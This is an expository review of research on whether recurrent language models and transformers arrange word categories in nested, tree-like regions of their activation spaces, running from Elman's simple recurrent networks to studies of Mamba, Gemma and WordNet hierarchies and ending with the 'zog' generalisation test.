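Because some features apply only within one category, a network can also combine the two arrangements, and each feature has to be tested separately. Transitivity (whether a verb takes an object) doesn't apply to nouns, so a direction for it could exist only in the verb region. Number applies to both nouns and verbs, and could have one shared direction or a separate one for each category.

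A suitable test language for Elman's architecture would have singular and plural forms of both animate and inanimate nouns, each form with an unrelated local code. A classifier would be trained to distinguish singular from plural on the animate nouns, then tested on the inanimate ones. The words before the noun would be the same in every comparison. Across many untrained networks, the classifier should do no better than chance on average, so reliable success after training would show that the network had learned a shared axis for number.

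## Do recurrent models of real text nest their categories?

Elman wrote the grammar of his miniature language, so he knew which categories to look for among its 29 words. English has many thousands of words and no single agreed set of categories. No published study appears to have tested whether a recurrent language model trained on ordinary English text keeps its word categories in nested regions. The closest studies group states by recent history, compare types of sentence, or read single concepts from a model's memory.

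### Early networks and LSTMs

In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues trained Elman's architecture on 106 sentences from a primary school reader. They replaced every word with its category, such as noun, pronoun or article, and added an end-of-sentence symbol, for ten symbols in all. The network had to predict the next symbol.

A network with two hidden units got 51 per cent of the symbols right, compared with 48 per cent for a model that used only the current symbol. Plotted in two dimensions, the network's states formed clusters within clusters. Nouns had their own cluster, which divided according to the symbol before the noun. The part for nouns after pronouns divided again according to the symbol before the pronoun.

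The hierarchical clustering that Schellhammer and colleagues described is a hierarchy of input histories, which recurrence can produce without training. The inputs were already categories, so the network never had to learn to group *dog* and *cat*. A larger region containing both nouns and pronouns would have been better evidence of a category tree, but they did not report one.

In a network with nine hidden units, some of the divisions were useful for prediction. When k-means sorted the network's states into eight clusters, three clusters contained states that followed nouns, at average positions of 3.1, 5.7 and 6.5 words into the sentence. The network predicted the end of the sentence from states in the last of these clusters.

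Later language models mostly replaced Elman's hidden layer with the LSTM, which has trainable gates that control how much information it keeps. Huebner and Willits found that LSTMs can learn semantic relationships among words. *Word Sense Disambiguation with LSTM* (2017) describes a method that takes a vector for the context of an ambiguous word from an LSTM, uses a small labelled corpus to build a vector for each sense, and classifies new sentences with those vectors. The method requires contexts that share a sense to have similar vectors, but it doesn't require the senses to form broader categories.

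*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) provides evidence that semantic categories in an LSTM's memory affect its predictions. The model read a list of nouns, then some other text, then a second list. The experiment measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each word. With up to 26 tokens between the lists, surprisal was about 5 per cent lower on the second list than on the first, but only when both lists came from the same semantic category. Repeating the nouns in a new order lowered surprisal about as much as repeating them in the original order, so the LSTM seems to have kept the gist of the list but not the order of its words.

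This experiment used categories at only one level. To test for a hierarchy, one could follow a list of birds with more birds, with fish or with tools. If the model's memory of birds also marks them as animals, surprisal should fall most for birds, less for fish and least for tools. A model could show this pattern only because birds and fish appear in similar texts, so the experimenter would also need to measure the model's internal states.

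### A hierarchy of sentence types

The most explicit claim of hierarchy in LSTM language models concerns sentences, not words. In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) studied 75 models, each trained on 2 to 20 million words. They compared five kinds of relative clause, such as *the song that the girl wrote*, with two kinds of sentence that join verbs with *and*.

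The researchers briefly trained each model on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how far surprisal fell on 50 test sentences of each type, which used different nouns and verbs. They corrected for surprisal's tendency to fall further on sentence types that were initially more surprising. They took a larger fall to mean that the model represented the training and test types more similarly.

Each type helped most with new sentences of the same type. Relative clauses also helped with other kinds of relative clause more than with sentences joined by *and*. Among relative clauses, the benefit was larger when both were passive or both were not, and when both left out words such as *that* or *that was* or both kept them. Passivity mattered slightly more. The result combines a broad split between relative clauses and sentences joined by *and* with two features that cross within the relative clauses.

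The models trained on more text were worse at tracking these abstract properties. Prasad and colleagues also found no evidence that tracking them improved a model's accuracy at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects.

The extra training changes the model's connections and doesn't measure distances between hidden states, which is an important limit of this method. If two sentence types both use the word *by* often, training on one could make *by* more likely and so reduce surprisal on the other, however the states are arranged.

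Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, tested explanations of this kind. They first repeated the experiment with a model that counts runs of up to four words and has no hidden states. For six of the seven sentence types, extra training on the same type still helped this model more than extra training on other types. They then trained the original LSTMs further on scrambled sentences, which kept the words but removed the syntax. The same-type advantage again appeared for six of the seven types. In both experiments, the benefit was largest when passivity and omission both matched and smallest when neither did.

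Neither baseline reproduced the whole upper split. The word-counting model grouped the sentences joined by *and*, while the scrambled-training baseline grouped the relative clauses. Both effects were smaller than in the original experiment. Kodner and Gupta attribute the LSTMs' larger effect to word order and vocabulary combined. This is plausible but unproven, since syntax could still account for some of the effect. Even so, the pattern is weak evidence for nested regions, because a model without hidden states can largely reproduce it.

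### Classifiers that count evidence

Recurrent networks can also learn to classify real text without arranging categories in a tree. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied LSTMs and similar networks that sort documents by topic. They began with an artificial language that had one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. Each evidence word moved the network's state in a fixed direction, so the state recorded the evidence as it accumulated.

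With three classes, the states filled a roughly equilateral triangle with a corner for each class. The triangle needs only two dimensions because adding equal evidence for every class doesn't change which class wins. In general, N mutually exclusive classes need N − 1 dimensions. Networks trained to sort news articles into three topics also produced an approximate triangle, in which a word such as *football* moved the state towards the sports corner.

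The network has to preserve its position in the triangle to retain the evidence. If each new word multiplies a small displacement by λ, the displacement lasts for about 1/|ln |λ|| words, which is 1.4 words for λ = 0.5 and about 100 for λ = 0.99. In the three-class networks, displacements lasted for about the length of a document in only two directions, both within the triangle. Most other displacements faded within a few words.

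The corners of an equilateral triangle are all the same distance apart, so they contain no hierarchy. When documents could have several labels at once, the states resembled a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which fits crossing regions better than nested ones. Aitken and colleagues could predict the shapes from how often each word occurred with each label. Training a recurrent network on text therefore doesn't guarantee a category tree. A network trained to predict the next word has different statistics to learn, which may make a tree more likely.

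### Two places to look in current models

Current recurrent language models include Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM. Unlike Elman's network, they stack many layers and have two kinds of internal vector whose spaces could contain category regions. Each layer has a recurrent state, which it carries from one word to the next. The residual stream is a vector for the current word. Each layer adds to it in turn, and the model predicts the next word from the final version. Elman's network used one hidden state for both purposes.

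Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update within one Mamba layer as

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

Here s_t is the recurrent state after word t, x_t is the layer's input from the residual stream, and y_t is the layer's output before it is processed further and returned to that stream. In Mamba, A, B and C can change with the input, so C controls which parts of the state reach the residual stream at each word.

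For example, suppose two states are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second number records whether the subject was plural. If C is (1, 0), both states contribute 1 to the output, so the difference between singular and plural doesn't reach the residual stream. If C changes to (0, 1) at the verb, the contributions become 0 and 1. The recurrent state separates singular from plural throughout, but the difference appears in the residual stream only at the verb, where it is needed.

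A region can also be clear in the residual stream but not in the recurrent state. The residual stream carries information about the current word directly, while the recurrent state mixes it with traces of earlier words, so evidence about one may not hold for the other. Tests of either also need an untrained network as a control, because states can cluster by recent words even when the weights are random, as they do in Elman's architecture.

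In September 2026, Wang and Reid showed that where in a model one looks can matter a lot. They measured how small changes in a recurrent state affect the final layer's output, averaged the effects over 1,000 ordinary prompts, and used the result to convert a state into scores for words. They built a similar converter for the residual stream, and neither converter required training on labelled concepts.

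One of their prompts asked what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. To answer, a model might first identify Seattle, which the prompt never names. In one layer of Mamba-2, *Seattle* was the highest-scoring word in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it fell outside the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end. A test of only the residual stream in the middle of the question would have missed *Seattle*.

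A question about the month whose birthstone is emerald had the opposite result. *May* became prominent in the residual stream near the end but never entered the recurrent state's top 100. Wang and Reid chose these examples as illustrations, but they also compared the two locations on six types of task, scoring from 0 to 1 how reliably the converter ranked the intermediate concept highly. For Mamba-2, the recurrent state scored higher on all six. On multi-step questions, it scored 0.557 and the residual stream 0.475, and combining them raised the score to 0.679. Scrambling the recurrent state's coordinates lowered the combined score to 0.431.

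A concept that the converter can read may still be hard to change in a useful way. Pushing both locations in Mamba-2 towards a new concept, such as *Brazil* in place of *Canada*, put the new concept among the model's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. Getting a model to answer a further question about the substituted concept was much harder. In Mamba-3, editing the recurrent state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both locations together never did.

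Wang and Reid tested individual concepts rather than category trees, but their converter could help test a tree. If the model's recurrent state contains both *bird* and the broader category *animal*, it should give *bird* a high score after *sparrow* or *robin* but not after *trout*. It should give *animal* a high score after any of the three and a low score after *hammer*. The regions themselves would still need a separate measurement.

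### Do recurrent models share features with transformers?

If recurrent models and transformers learned the same features, evidence about categories in transformers might apply to both. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues reported in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026) that 99.98 per cent of the features in a small Mamba model had a close counterpart in a small transformer, Pythia-70m, but this figure is much less impressive than it sounds.

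They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, ideally with only a few active at a time. From the residual stream halfway up each model, they obtained 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded the tokens on which each feature was active. For every Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the largest Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is.

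Nagaraj and colleagues counted a feature as aligned if its overlap was above 0.35, and 12,285 of the Mamba features passed. The highest overlap they found was only 0.41 out of a possible 1. If two features are active equally often, an overlap of 0.41 means that each is inactive on about 42 per cent of the tokens where the other is active. At 0.35, the figure is about 48 per cent.

Nagaraj and colleagues based the threshold on the range of results and had no random baseline to compare it with. They acknowledge this and the advantage of searching a larger set of Pythia features. Chance could matter a lot, because each Mamba feature had 32,768 possible partners and several could share the same one. The overlap also depends on how often features are active. A Mamba feature that is active on 40 per cent of tokens has an overlap of 0.40 with any Pythia feature that is always active, whatever either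 represents. Firing rates and a comparison with shuffled features would show whether this explains the unusually narrow range of scores.

They also suggest that Mamba's limited recurrent memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns in one feature. Their main example is a Mamba feature that activates on web-address slashes, hyphens and capital letters, which they match with a Pythia feature for line breaks after times in tables. But they examined the residual stream, not the recurrent state, and the smaller set of Mamba features could have caused the mixing.

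Even a reliable match between the models would not test nesting. If every token that activates a *bird* feature also activates an *animal* feature, the *bird* tokens are nested inside the *animal* tokens. But if *animal* is active five times as often, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.2. A better test would compare features within one model and measure what share of the *bird* tokens also activate *animal*, and what share of the *animal* tokens also activate *bird*.

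A broader comparison gives somewhat better evidence that recurrent models and transformers can organise sentences alike. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024, later updated with newer models) covers 43 models, including Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. The study took each layer's vector at the full stop of each of about 7,700 artificial sentences, then measured how well 12 sentence properties predicted the distances between those vectors. The correlation between predicted and actual distances peaked at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers.

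Release date and model family predicted which models relied on similar properties, but whether a model was recurrent made little difference. For example, the type of relative clause strongly affected distances in a middle layer of one Mamba model, which is recurrent, and one large Pythia model, which is a transformer. It had little effect in a comparable layer of Qwen3, also a transformer. The sentences crossed the type of relative clause with its position, so the study measured how much these crossed features mattered and did not test whether categories form a tree.

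Jalouzot and colleagues left out Pythia-70m because its layers did not reliably distinguish the types and positions of relative clauses. Nagaraj and colleagues used this transformer, so a match between its features and Mamba's would be poor evidence that Mamba represents sentence structure as larger transformers do.

### Recovering distances in WordNet

*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant method for testing a large category tree, although it included no recurrent language model. The researchers tried to recover WordNet distances from transformers trained on text and from models trained on speech. They used about 35,000 nouns and noun phrases and measured the distance between two of them by counting the links on the shortest WordNet path. They left out verbs because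 separating nouns from verbs could have produced a high score even if the recovered distances showed no detail within either category.

They fitted a linear map that reduced each activation vector to 200 numbers, so that squared distances between the new vectors matched the WordNet distances as closely as possible. On words not used in the fitting, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.29 for Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.41 for Llama 2 with 13 billion.

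This test is stricter than it looks because it uses squared distances. Suppose the top of the tree is at (0, 0, 0), animal at (1, 0, 0), bird at (1, 1, 0) and fish at (1, 0, 1). Bird and fish are two links apart, and their squared distance is also two. Squared distance equals the number of links in any tree if each link has its own axis. A perfect fit would therefore require every link to add a new direction at right angles to the others, at least after the linear map. Correlations of 0.29 and 0.41 show that the vectors contain some information about the tree but are far from that arrangement.

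Some of the text models' score may also come from shared words. *Dog* and *hunting dog* are close in WordNet, and a model could place them together because both contain *dog*. Orhan and colleagues identified this problem in the speech models, where models trained only on music or environmental sounds also obtained small positive scores. They also did not observe semantic categories emerging in sequence, although Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that broad distinctions usually appear first.

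WordNet isn't a perfect tree either, since some meanings have several parents. Nava and Wyart had to choose one parent for each of these meanings before testing their theory. A model that represented all the original links would need some regions that overlap without one containing the other.

The closest evidence about class relations in recurrent models is indirect. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, disrupted activations in a small Mamba model's recurrent layers and tested it on factual prompts. For facts of the form "X is a subclass of Y", perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 71 to 139. But it rose for all nine kinds of fact they tested, and by a larger proportion for seven of the other eight. The disruption damaged the model's factual predictions in general, so the result isn't evidence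 of a separate structure for categories.

Researchers could apply Orhan and colleagues' method directly to Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM, with separate maps for the recurrent state and the residual stream. Both maps should use the same held-out nouns in the same contexts, with no words shared between the training and test phrases. Researchers would also need untrained models and shuffled trees as controls, particularly for the recurrent state. It usually contains many more numbers than the residual stream, so a flexible map is more likely to fit a tree by accident.

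## What do tests on transformers add?

Researchers have tested the geometry of category hierarchies most precisely in transformers, which are not recurrent. Each layer of a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on the vectors for earlier words, instead of passing a hidden state from one word to the next. Findings about transformers therefore apply to recurrent networks only by analogy.

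Transformers and recurrent language models are most alike at the output. Park and colleagues divide a language model into two parts. The first turns the text so far into one final vector. The second is a table with a row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, which turns that vector into probabilities in the way Wang's theorem assumes. Modern recurrent language models usually end with the same kind of table, V, so the same definitions could apply to them. But the tests examine the rows of the table, which give each word one fixed vector, whereas Elman's claim was about hidden states, which differ each time a word occurs.

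### Categories as vectors

According to Park and colleagues, adding the animal vector to the final vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between a mammal and a bird. Adding any vector to the final vector changes the log odds between two words by the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the words' rows. The odds between two animal words, such as *cat* and *dog*, therefore stay the same only if their rows have the same dot product with the animal vector. In an ideal representation, this dot product is the same for every animal word and, with a suitable choice of origin, zero for every other word.

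These scores determine both the length and the direction of a category's vector, so one can add and subtract category vectors. Park and colleagues proved that if such vectors exist, a child category's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to the parent's vector. The step from mammal to bird is also at right angles to both the animal vector and the step from plant to animal. The vectors for a set of alternatives are the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape. For four alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, the polytope is a tetrahedron.

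Angles between rows depend on how one scales the space. Doubling the first coordinate of every row and halving the first coordinate of the final vector leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the angles between the rows. Park and colleagues chose a scaling called whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

Here γ(y) is the row for word y, γ̄ is the average row, and Cov(γ) measures how the rows' coordinates vary together. The rescaled rows average to zero and vary equally in every direction.

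Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they used 70 per cent of the words to find a direction along which those words had similar, high scores. They scored the held-out words and a set of random words on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else. For the nouns, held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the rows among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. Results for LLaMA-3 were largely the same.

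They also added the step from plant to animal to the final vector. The log odds of an animal word over a plant word rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of a reptile over a mammal changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair of words still rose or fell by a factor of about three. Whatever the text, all these changes are dot products between the added vector and the rows, so this test measures the same geometry again and is not independent evidence of how the model processes sentences.

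The right angle between parent and refinement doesn't guarantee that the region for birds lies inside the region for animals. Suppose the animal vector is (2, 0) and the bird vector is (2, 1), and a point counts as a bird if its dot product with the bird vector is 5, the bird vector's squared length. The point (2, 1) passes, but so does (0, 5), which has a dot product of zero with the animal vector. So a point can pass the test for birds and fail the test for animals. Real bird words may all score highly on both, but that depends on where the words are.

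### Right angles from random categories

In response to a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Golechha and colleagues found the same right angles and polytopes in random rows and nonsense categories, including one that contained *toaster*, *penguin* and *cactus*. They also tested emotions and found that words for joy clustered around zero along the axis for sadness, although one might expect opposites to have negative scores.

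Their explanation starts with a space that has at least as many dimensions as there are words. Whitening can then put all the word vectors exactly at right angles to each other, and any consistent hierarchy, even an invented one, will satisfy the theorem. Gemma has about 256,000 vocabulary items in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't do this exactly, but random vectors in that many dimensions are already nearly at right angles.

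The polytopes are even weaker evidence. Four corners span only a three-dimensional slice of the space, and a random vector has essentially no chance of landing in that slice. Almost any four categories will therefore form a tetrahedron with no other category inside it.

This matters for later work that uses the same method. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models. The languages in each family formed a shape like a tetrahedron, and the Germanic one was roughly at right angles to the direction for the family. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can produce right angles between many concepts. They put more weight on the exceptions, since the directions that overlapped tended to involve related languages. This is better evidence because random vectors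 would not be expected to overlap in that pattern.

However, high dimensions alone don't explain why the step from a parent's vector to its child's is at right angles to the parent's vector. If the bird and animal vectors were unrelated, equally long and at right angles to each other, the step from animal to bird would have a cosine of −0.71 with the animal vector, because the step subtracts that vector. A cosine near zero requires the two categories to have something in common. In a made-up hierarchy, they share the words themselves, because every word that determines the child's vector also helps determine the parent's.

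### What the controls rule out

In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from zero. So not every pair of categories gives a right angle. The control provides little evidence about training, though, because unrelated vectors would also give a cosine far from zero, about −0.71.

In another control, for the shared words, Park and colleagues estimated each category from a random 70 per cent of its words, drawn independently, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The real rows still gave a cosine near zero, but the shuffled rows gave about −0.2.

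A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a parent has n words, a child has half of them, and all the rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If each category's vector is the average of its sample, their dot product is 1/n on average. The parent's squared length is larger, at 1/(0.7n), so the step from parent to child points slightly against the parent vector, with a cosine of about −0.24.

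The real rows avoid this because animal words resemble each other, so two different samples of them give nearly the same vector. The control therefore rules out shared words as the whole explanation. Like the test on held-out words, it shows that the members of a category have a common component. A nonsense category would fail both tests, because there is no reason to expect a vector fitted to *toaster* and *penguin* to fit other words on the same random list.

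Nava and Wyart's test on Gemma avoids the problem of shared words in another way. Each position in their 15-word trees is a single word with its own row, so *bird* is represented by its own row rather than by an average over kinds of bird. As with word2vec, they measured how much the leading directions overlapped with the predicted ones. The overlap between two sets of k directions is 1 if they span the same space and averages k/15 if they are random, so chance would give 0.13 for k = 2.

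Gemma's overlap was well above that of a control that shuffled which word went with which row. Shuffling keeps the same cloud of vectors, so the number of dimensions and the shape of the cloud can't explain the difference. The result also held without whitening, so rescaling didn't cause it. Word statistics could still explain it, and the same pattern appeared in vectors that Nava and Wyart built directly from word counts. Gemma's rows therefore do encode a hierarchy, but it need not be specific to transformers.

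### Teaching a model a new tree

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) compared existing transformers before and after teaching them an invented hierarchy, a comparison that shuffled rows can't provide. They arranged eight entities in a balanced tree with three levels of branching. Each category had two properties that all its members shared, and every name and property was made up of nonsense words, as in *bisder chubbles bragely*.

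The researchers continued the models' ordinary training for 10,000 steps and mixed in sentences stating these facts during the first half. These sentences made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the text and never named a category. Shared properties were the only sign that two entities belonged together.

Afterwards, Sobotka and colleagues clustered the entities' vectors from the eighth layer of each model, which is halfway through OLMo 2 and two thirds of the way through Pythia. The clustering recovered the exact tree from the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and almost the exact tree from the smaller Pythia. It did not recover the tree from either model before the new training. Eight items can form 315 balanced trees, so even an algorithm that assumed a balanced tree would rarely find the right one by chance.

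Elman's tree lacked this kind of comparison. It shows that training on next-word prediction can create a hierarchy of distances that doesn't come from the spelling of the names or the architecture. The earlier models are not a fully untrained control, because they had already learned ordinary English, but they had never encountered these categories. The clustering measures only distances, so it doesn't test for boundaries or right angles.

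The models' predictions also reflected the new categories. After learning a further property of one entity, the models gave that property a higher probability for the entity's closest relative than they gave to properties learned about more distant entities. This difference disappeared when the training text left out the shared properties, and it faded once the sentences about the hierarchy stopped. These results connect the categories to behaviour, but showing that the clusters cause the difference would require editing the vectors.

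When trained on the same text, larger models extended properties along the tree less strongly. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the larger models memorised individual facts quickly, which made grouping the entities less necessary. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks, where a network with three hidden units merged the different ways of reaching a grammatical state, while one with 15 kept them separate. If the same holds for word categories, training would push a network as large as Elman's less strongly towards forming a tree than a smaller one.

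### Inside the layers

Park and colleagues' whitening uses the output table, so their method applies only to the final layer. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar geometry across the layers of a model. The average cosine between a child's vector and its parent's was about 0.72, and the step from parent to child was roughly at right angles to the parent's vector. The steps from a parent to two of its children had an average cosine of about −0.30, so siblings tended to differ from their parent in opposing directions.

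Some of this would occur in random data. If a parent's vector were the average of four unrelated children of equal length, each step from parent to child would be at right angles to the parent, and two siblings' steps would have a cosine of −0.33. But the cosine between parent and child would be only 0.5, well below the reported 0.72, which suggests that siblings have more in common than unrelated vectors would. The comparison is rough because real categories have different numbers of children.

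A different measure suggests that layers vary in how tree-like they are. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses Gromov hyperbolicity, which is calculated from the distances among four points. For each of the three ways to split the points into two pairs, the distances within the pairs are added together. On a tree, the two largest totals are equal, so the gap between them measures the departure from a tree. The gap was large in the middle layers and usually smaller in the final ones.

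A tree-like pattern doesn't necessarily reflect categories. The points were the vectors for all the words in a prompt, so the pattern could come from the grammar of a sentence or the structure of an argument. Points along a straight line also have no gap, because a line is a tree without branches. To connect the measure with word categories, one would need to fix the category tree in advance and compare distances in it with distances between the model's vectors.

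Context complicates this further, because it also moves a word's vector. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about, for example, the word's sensory properties or a typical situation. They measured how far and in what direction each word's vector moved. No single direction dominated, as the leading one accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones.

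In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, a change in the previous state shifts the states for all words in the same way before the squashing function is applied. So a boundary that separates animals from plants in one context may transfer to other contexts more easily in Elman's network than in a transformer. Tests that give each word one fixed vector can't detect a failure to transfer in either kind of network.

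### Looking for literal containment

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, comes closest to defining categories in transformers as regions inside regions. Each attribute, such as having feathers, has a direction d_m and a threshold, and a shift of the space can often set all the thresholds to zero. A category with the set of attributes Y then has the region

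R(Y) = {v : v · d_m ≥ 0 for every attribute m in Y}

If birds have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles also hunt, the region for eagles must satisfy every condition for birds and one more, so it lies inside the region for birds. Here, the child category's region keeps the parent's conditions, unlike in Park and colleagues' theory. The regions for two categories can also overlap without either containing the other.

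However, the containment follows from the definition and would hold for random directions too. Experiments need to test whether the words fall in the right regions. Xiong built five sets of WordNet concepts, covering animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and used GPT-4o to choose their attributes and decide which concepts had them. He reports evidence that model vectors encode the resulting hierarchy.

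Xiong's measure of inclusion is a graded score that averages how strongly the narrower concept has each attribute, with more weight on attributes that are strong in the broader one. Xiong scales each concept's list of attribute scores to length 1, so each attribute score is between −1 and 1, and a logistic function turns it into a value between 0.27 and 0.73. The inclusion score therefore can't exceed 0.73, even when a concept is compared with itself, and a score of 0.6 would mean little without the scores for unrelated pairs.

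Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether a model's middle layers place items under the right parent, one level at a time. Given "Osaka is part of", they used the model's own computation to estimate a linear map from the vector for *Osaka* to a later vector for *Japan*:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the child's vector and o is the parent's; W is not the recurrent table of connections. The method fits a separate map for each level of each hierarchy, using eight examples. Running the map backwards gives each possible parent a direction in the space of child vectors. The method then assigns a child to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector.

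The five hierarchies covered locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and the four models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They included only relations that a model had identified correctly in a multiple-choice question.

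Accuracy was mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, lowest for research topics and highest for organisations. It was best when the inverted maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of more than 3,000 in the smallest model and 5,000 in the largest. Information about parents therefore occupies a small part of the space, though far more than the single direction a simple split would need.

Changing the models' predictions was harder. The researchers subtracted the direction for the original parent, added the direction for another, and checked whether the new parent became more probable than the old one. This worked between 12 and 75 per cent of the time. The lowest rate was in the largest model, Qwen3 14B, even though the maps identified an organism's parent 80 per cent of the time in that model. A linear map can evidently find category information in places where changing it has little effect on the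 output.

The directions that affected predictions depended on the subject matter. Maps fitted to one hierarchy often identified parents in another, but edits based on them succeeded much less often. Sakata and colleagues still argue that the hierarchies have similar shapes. On a measure of how the points join into clusters and loops, the average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns. But they passed the hierarchies' vectors through the fitted maps and scaled them to length 1, while they took the ordinary nouns' vectors directly from the model. This processing may explain some of the difference.

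The method's errors directly test whether one region contains another. In Llama 3.1, the method correctly placed *dolphin* under Cetacea, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but at the next level it chose Fish instead of Mammal. This combination would be impossible if the region for Cetacea lay wholly inside the region for mammals. In another case, the method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and then in Eastern Asia, which is correct for Leping but not for India. In a third, it correctly placed a topic under computer science but then chose social sciences as the broader field.

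These errors may come from the maps rather than the model. Each level has its own map, nothing forces the maps to agree, and the model had chosen the correct parents in the multiple-choice questions. The published chains are also selected examples, so they don't show how often each kind of error occurs. Counting the errors would give a good measure of nesting. For example, the method might choose the right broad category for 80 per cent of all items. Among the items it had placed correctly one level down, that figure would still be 80 per cent if the levels were independent, but 100 per cent if they were strictly nested.

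## Does the arrangement help with new combinations of words?

If a network places a word in the right region, it may be able to handle that word in sentences it has never met. The output connections V compute a score for each possible next word, v · h, where h is the hidden state and v is that word's row of V. If another state h′ is no farther than r from h, the two scores satisfy

|v · h′ − v · h| ≤ |v| r

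If the states for a new noun fall close to those for *man*, the network would therefore make the same predictions after both words, including verbs that had never followed the new noun in training.

Nested regions could also help when the network has learned only a word's broad category. Suppose *woman* leads to the state (2, 1) and *cat* to (2, −1), the score for *eat* is the first coordinate, and the score for *think* is the second. A new word at (2, 0) gets the same score for *eat* as the other two, and a score for *think* halfway between theirs. The network would treat the new word as animate, but not specifically as a person or an animal.

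In this kind of inheritance, a new word from a familiar category fills a familiar slot. Recombination is harder because the network has to track which word fills which slot, as in *dog chase cat* and *cat chase dog*. Placing *dog* near *cat* in activation space doesn't help with this, and may make it harder by making the representations of the two sentences more similar.

### The word *zog*

In 1995 Elman wrote that what the network had learned allowed it to respond sensibly to unfamiliar words in familiar contexts, based on a test from the 1990 paper. He froze the trained network, invented the word *zog*, and gave it a code the network had never received. He then generated 10,000 new sentences with *zog* wherever *man* could occur, ran them through the network once, and clustered the average states. *Zog* had the same relation to the other words as *man* had in the original tree.

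If *zog*'s code used one of the two spare places in the input, the information that put *zog* there must have come from the preceding words. Training changes a connection from an input unit in proportion to the unit's activity, so connections from a unit that is always off during training keep their random starting values. The contribution U x_t from *zog* was therefore arbitrary and carried no information specific to humans.

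Those words usually contain no such information. If the sentence templates are equally likely, human nouns begin a sentence in seven of their nine appearances. In those seven, the word before the noun belongs to the previous sentence, which the generator chose independently. The state just before a sentence-initial *zog* is, on average, the same as the state before a sentence-initial *cat* or *rock*, so the network can't tell from it that *zog* is human.

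Plate's objection to averaging applies fully to *zog*, because the network has learned nothing about the word itself. *Zog* appeared in the same mixture of contexts as *man*, and other nouns appeared in different mixtures. By the same count, animal nouns begin a sentence in four of six appearances and inanimate nouns in one of four. Averaging alone could therefore group *zog* with the human nouns.

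A test of inheritance would look at the predictions after individual tokens. After a sentence-initial *man*, the network should predict *think* or *sleep* as well as *eat*, but it has no basis for predicting *think* more strongly after *zog* than after any other unknown noun. The published result is a tree of averages, which can't show whether the network treated *zog* as human.

### Relative clauses

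Sentences of two or three words leave little room for recombination, so Elman moved to a richer language. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used singular and plural nouns, the names *John* and *Mary*, verbs in both forms, the word *who*, and a full stop. The main rules were:

- a sentence is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop;
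- a noun phrase is a name, a noun, or a noun with a relative clause;
- a verb phrase is a verb, with or without a noun phrase as its object;
- a relative clause is *who* followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase, or by a verb phrase alone.

The grammar allowed sentences such as *boys who girls who dogs chase see hear*, because a relative clause could contain a noun phrase with its own relative clause. Subjects and verbs had to agree in number. Some verbs required an object, some allowed one and some could not take one. Each word form again had its own local code.

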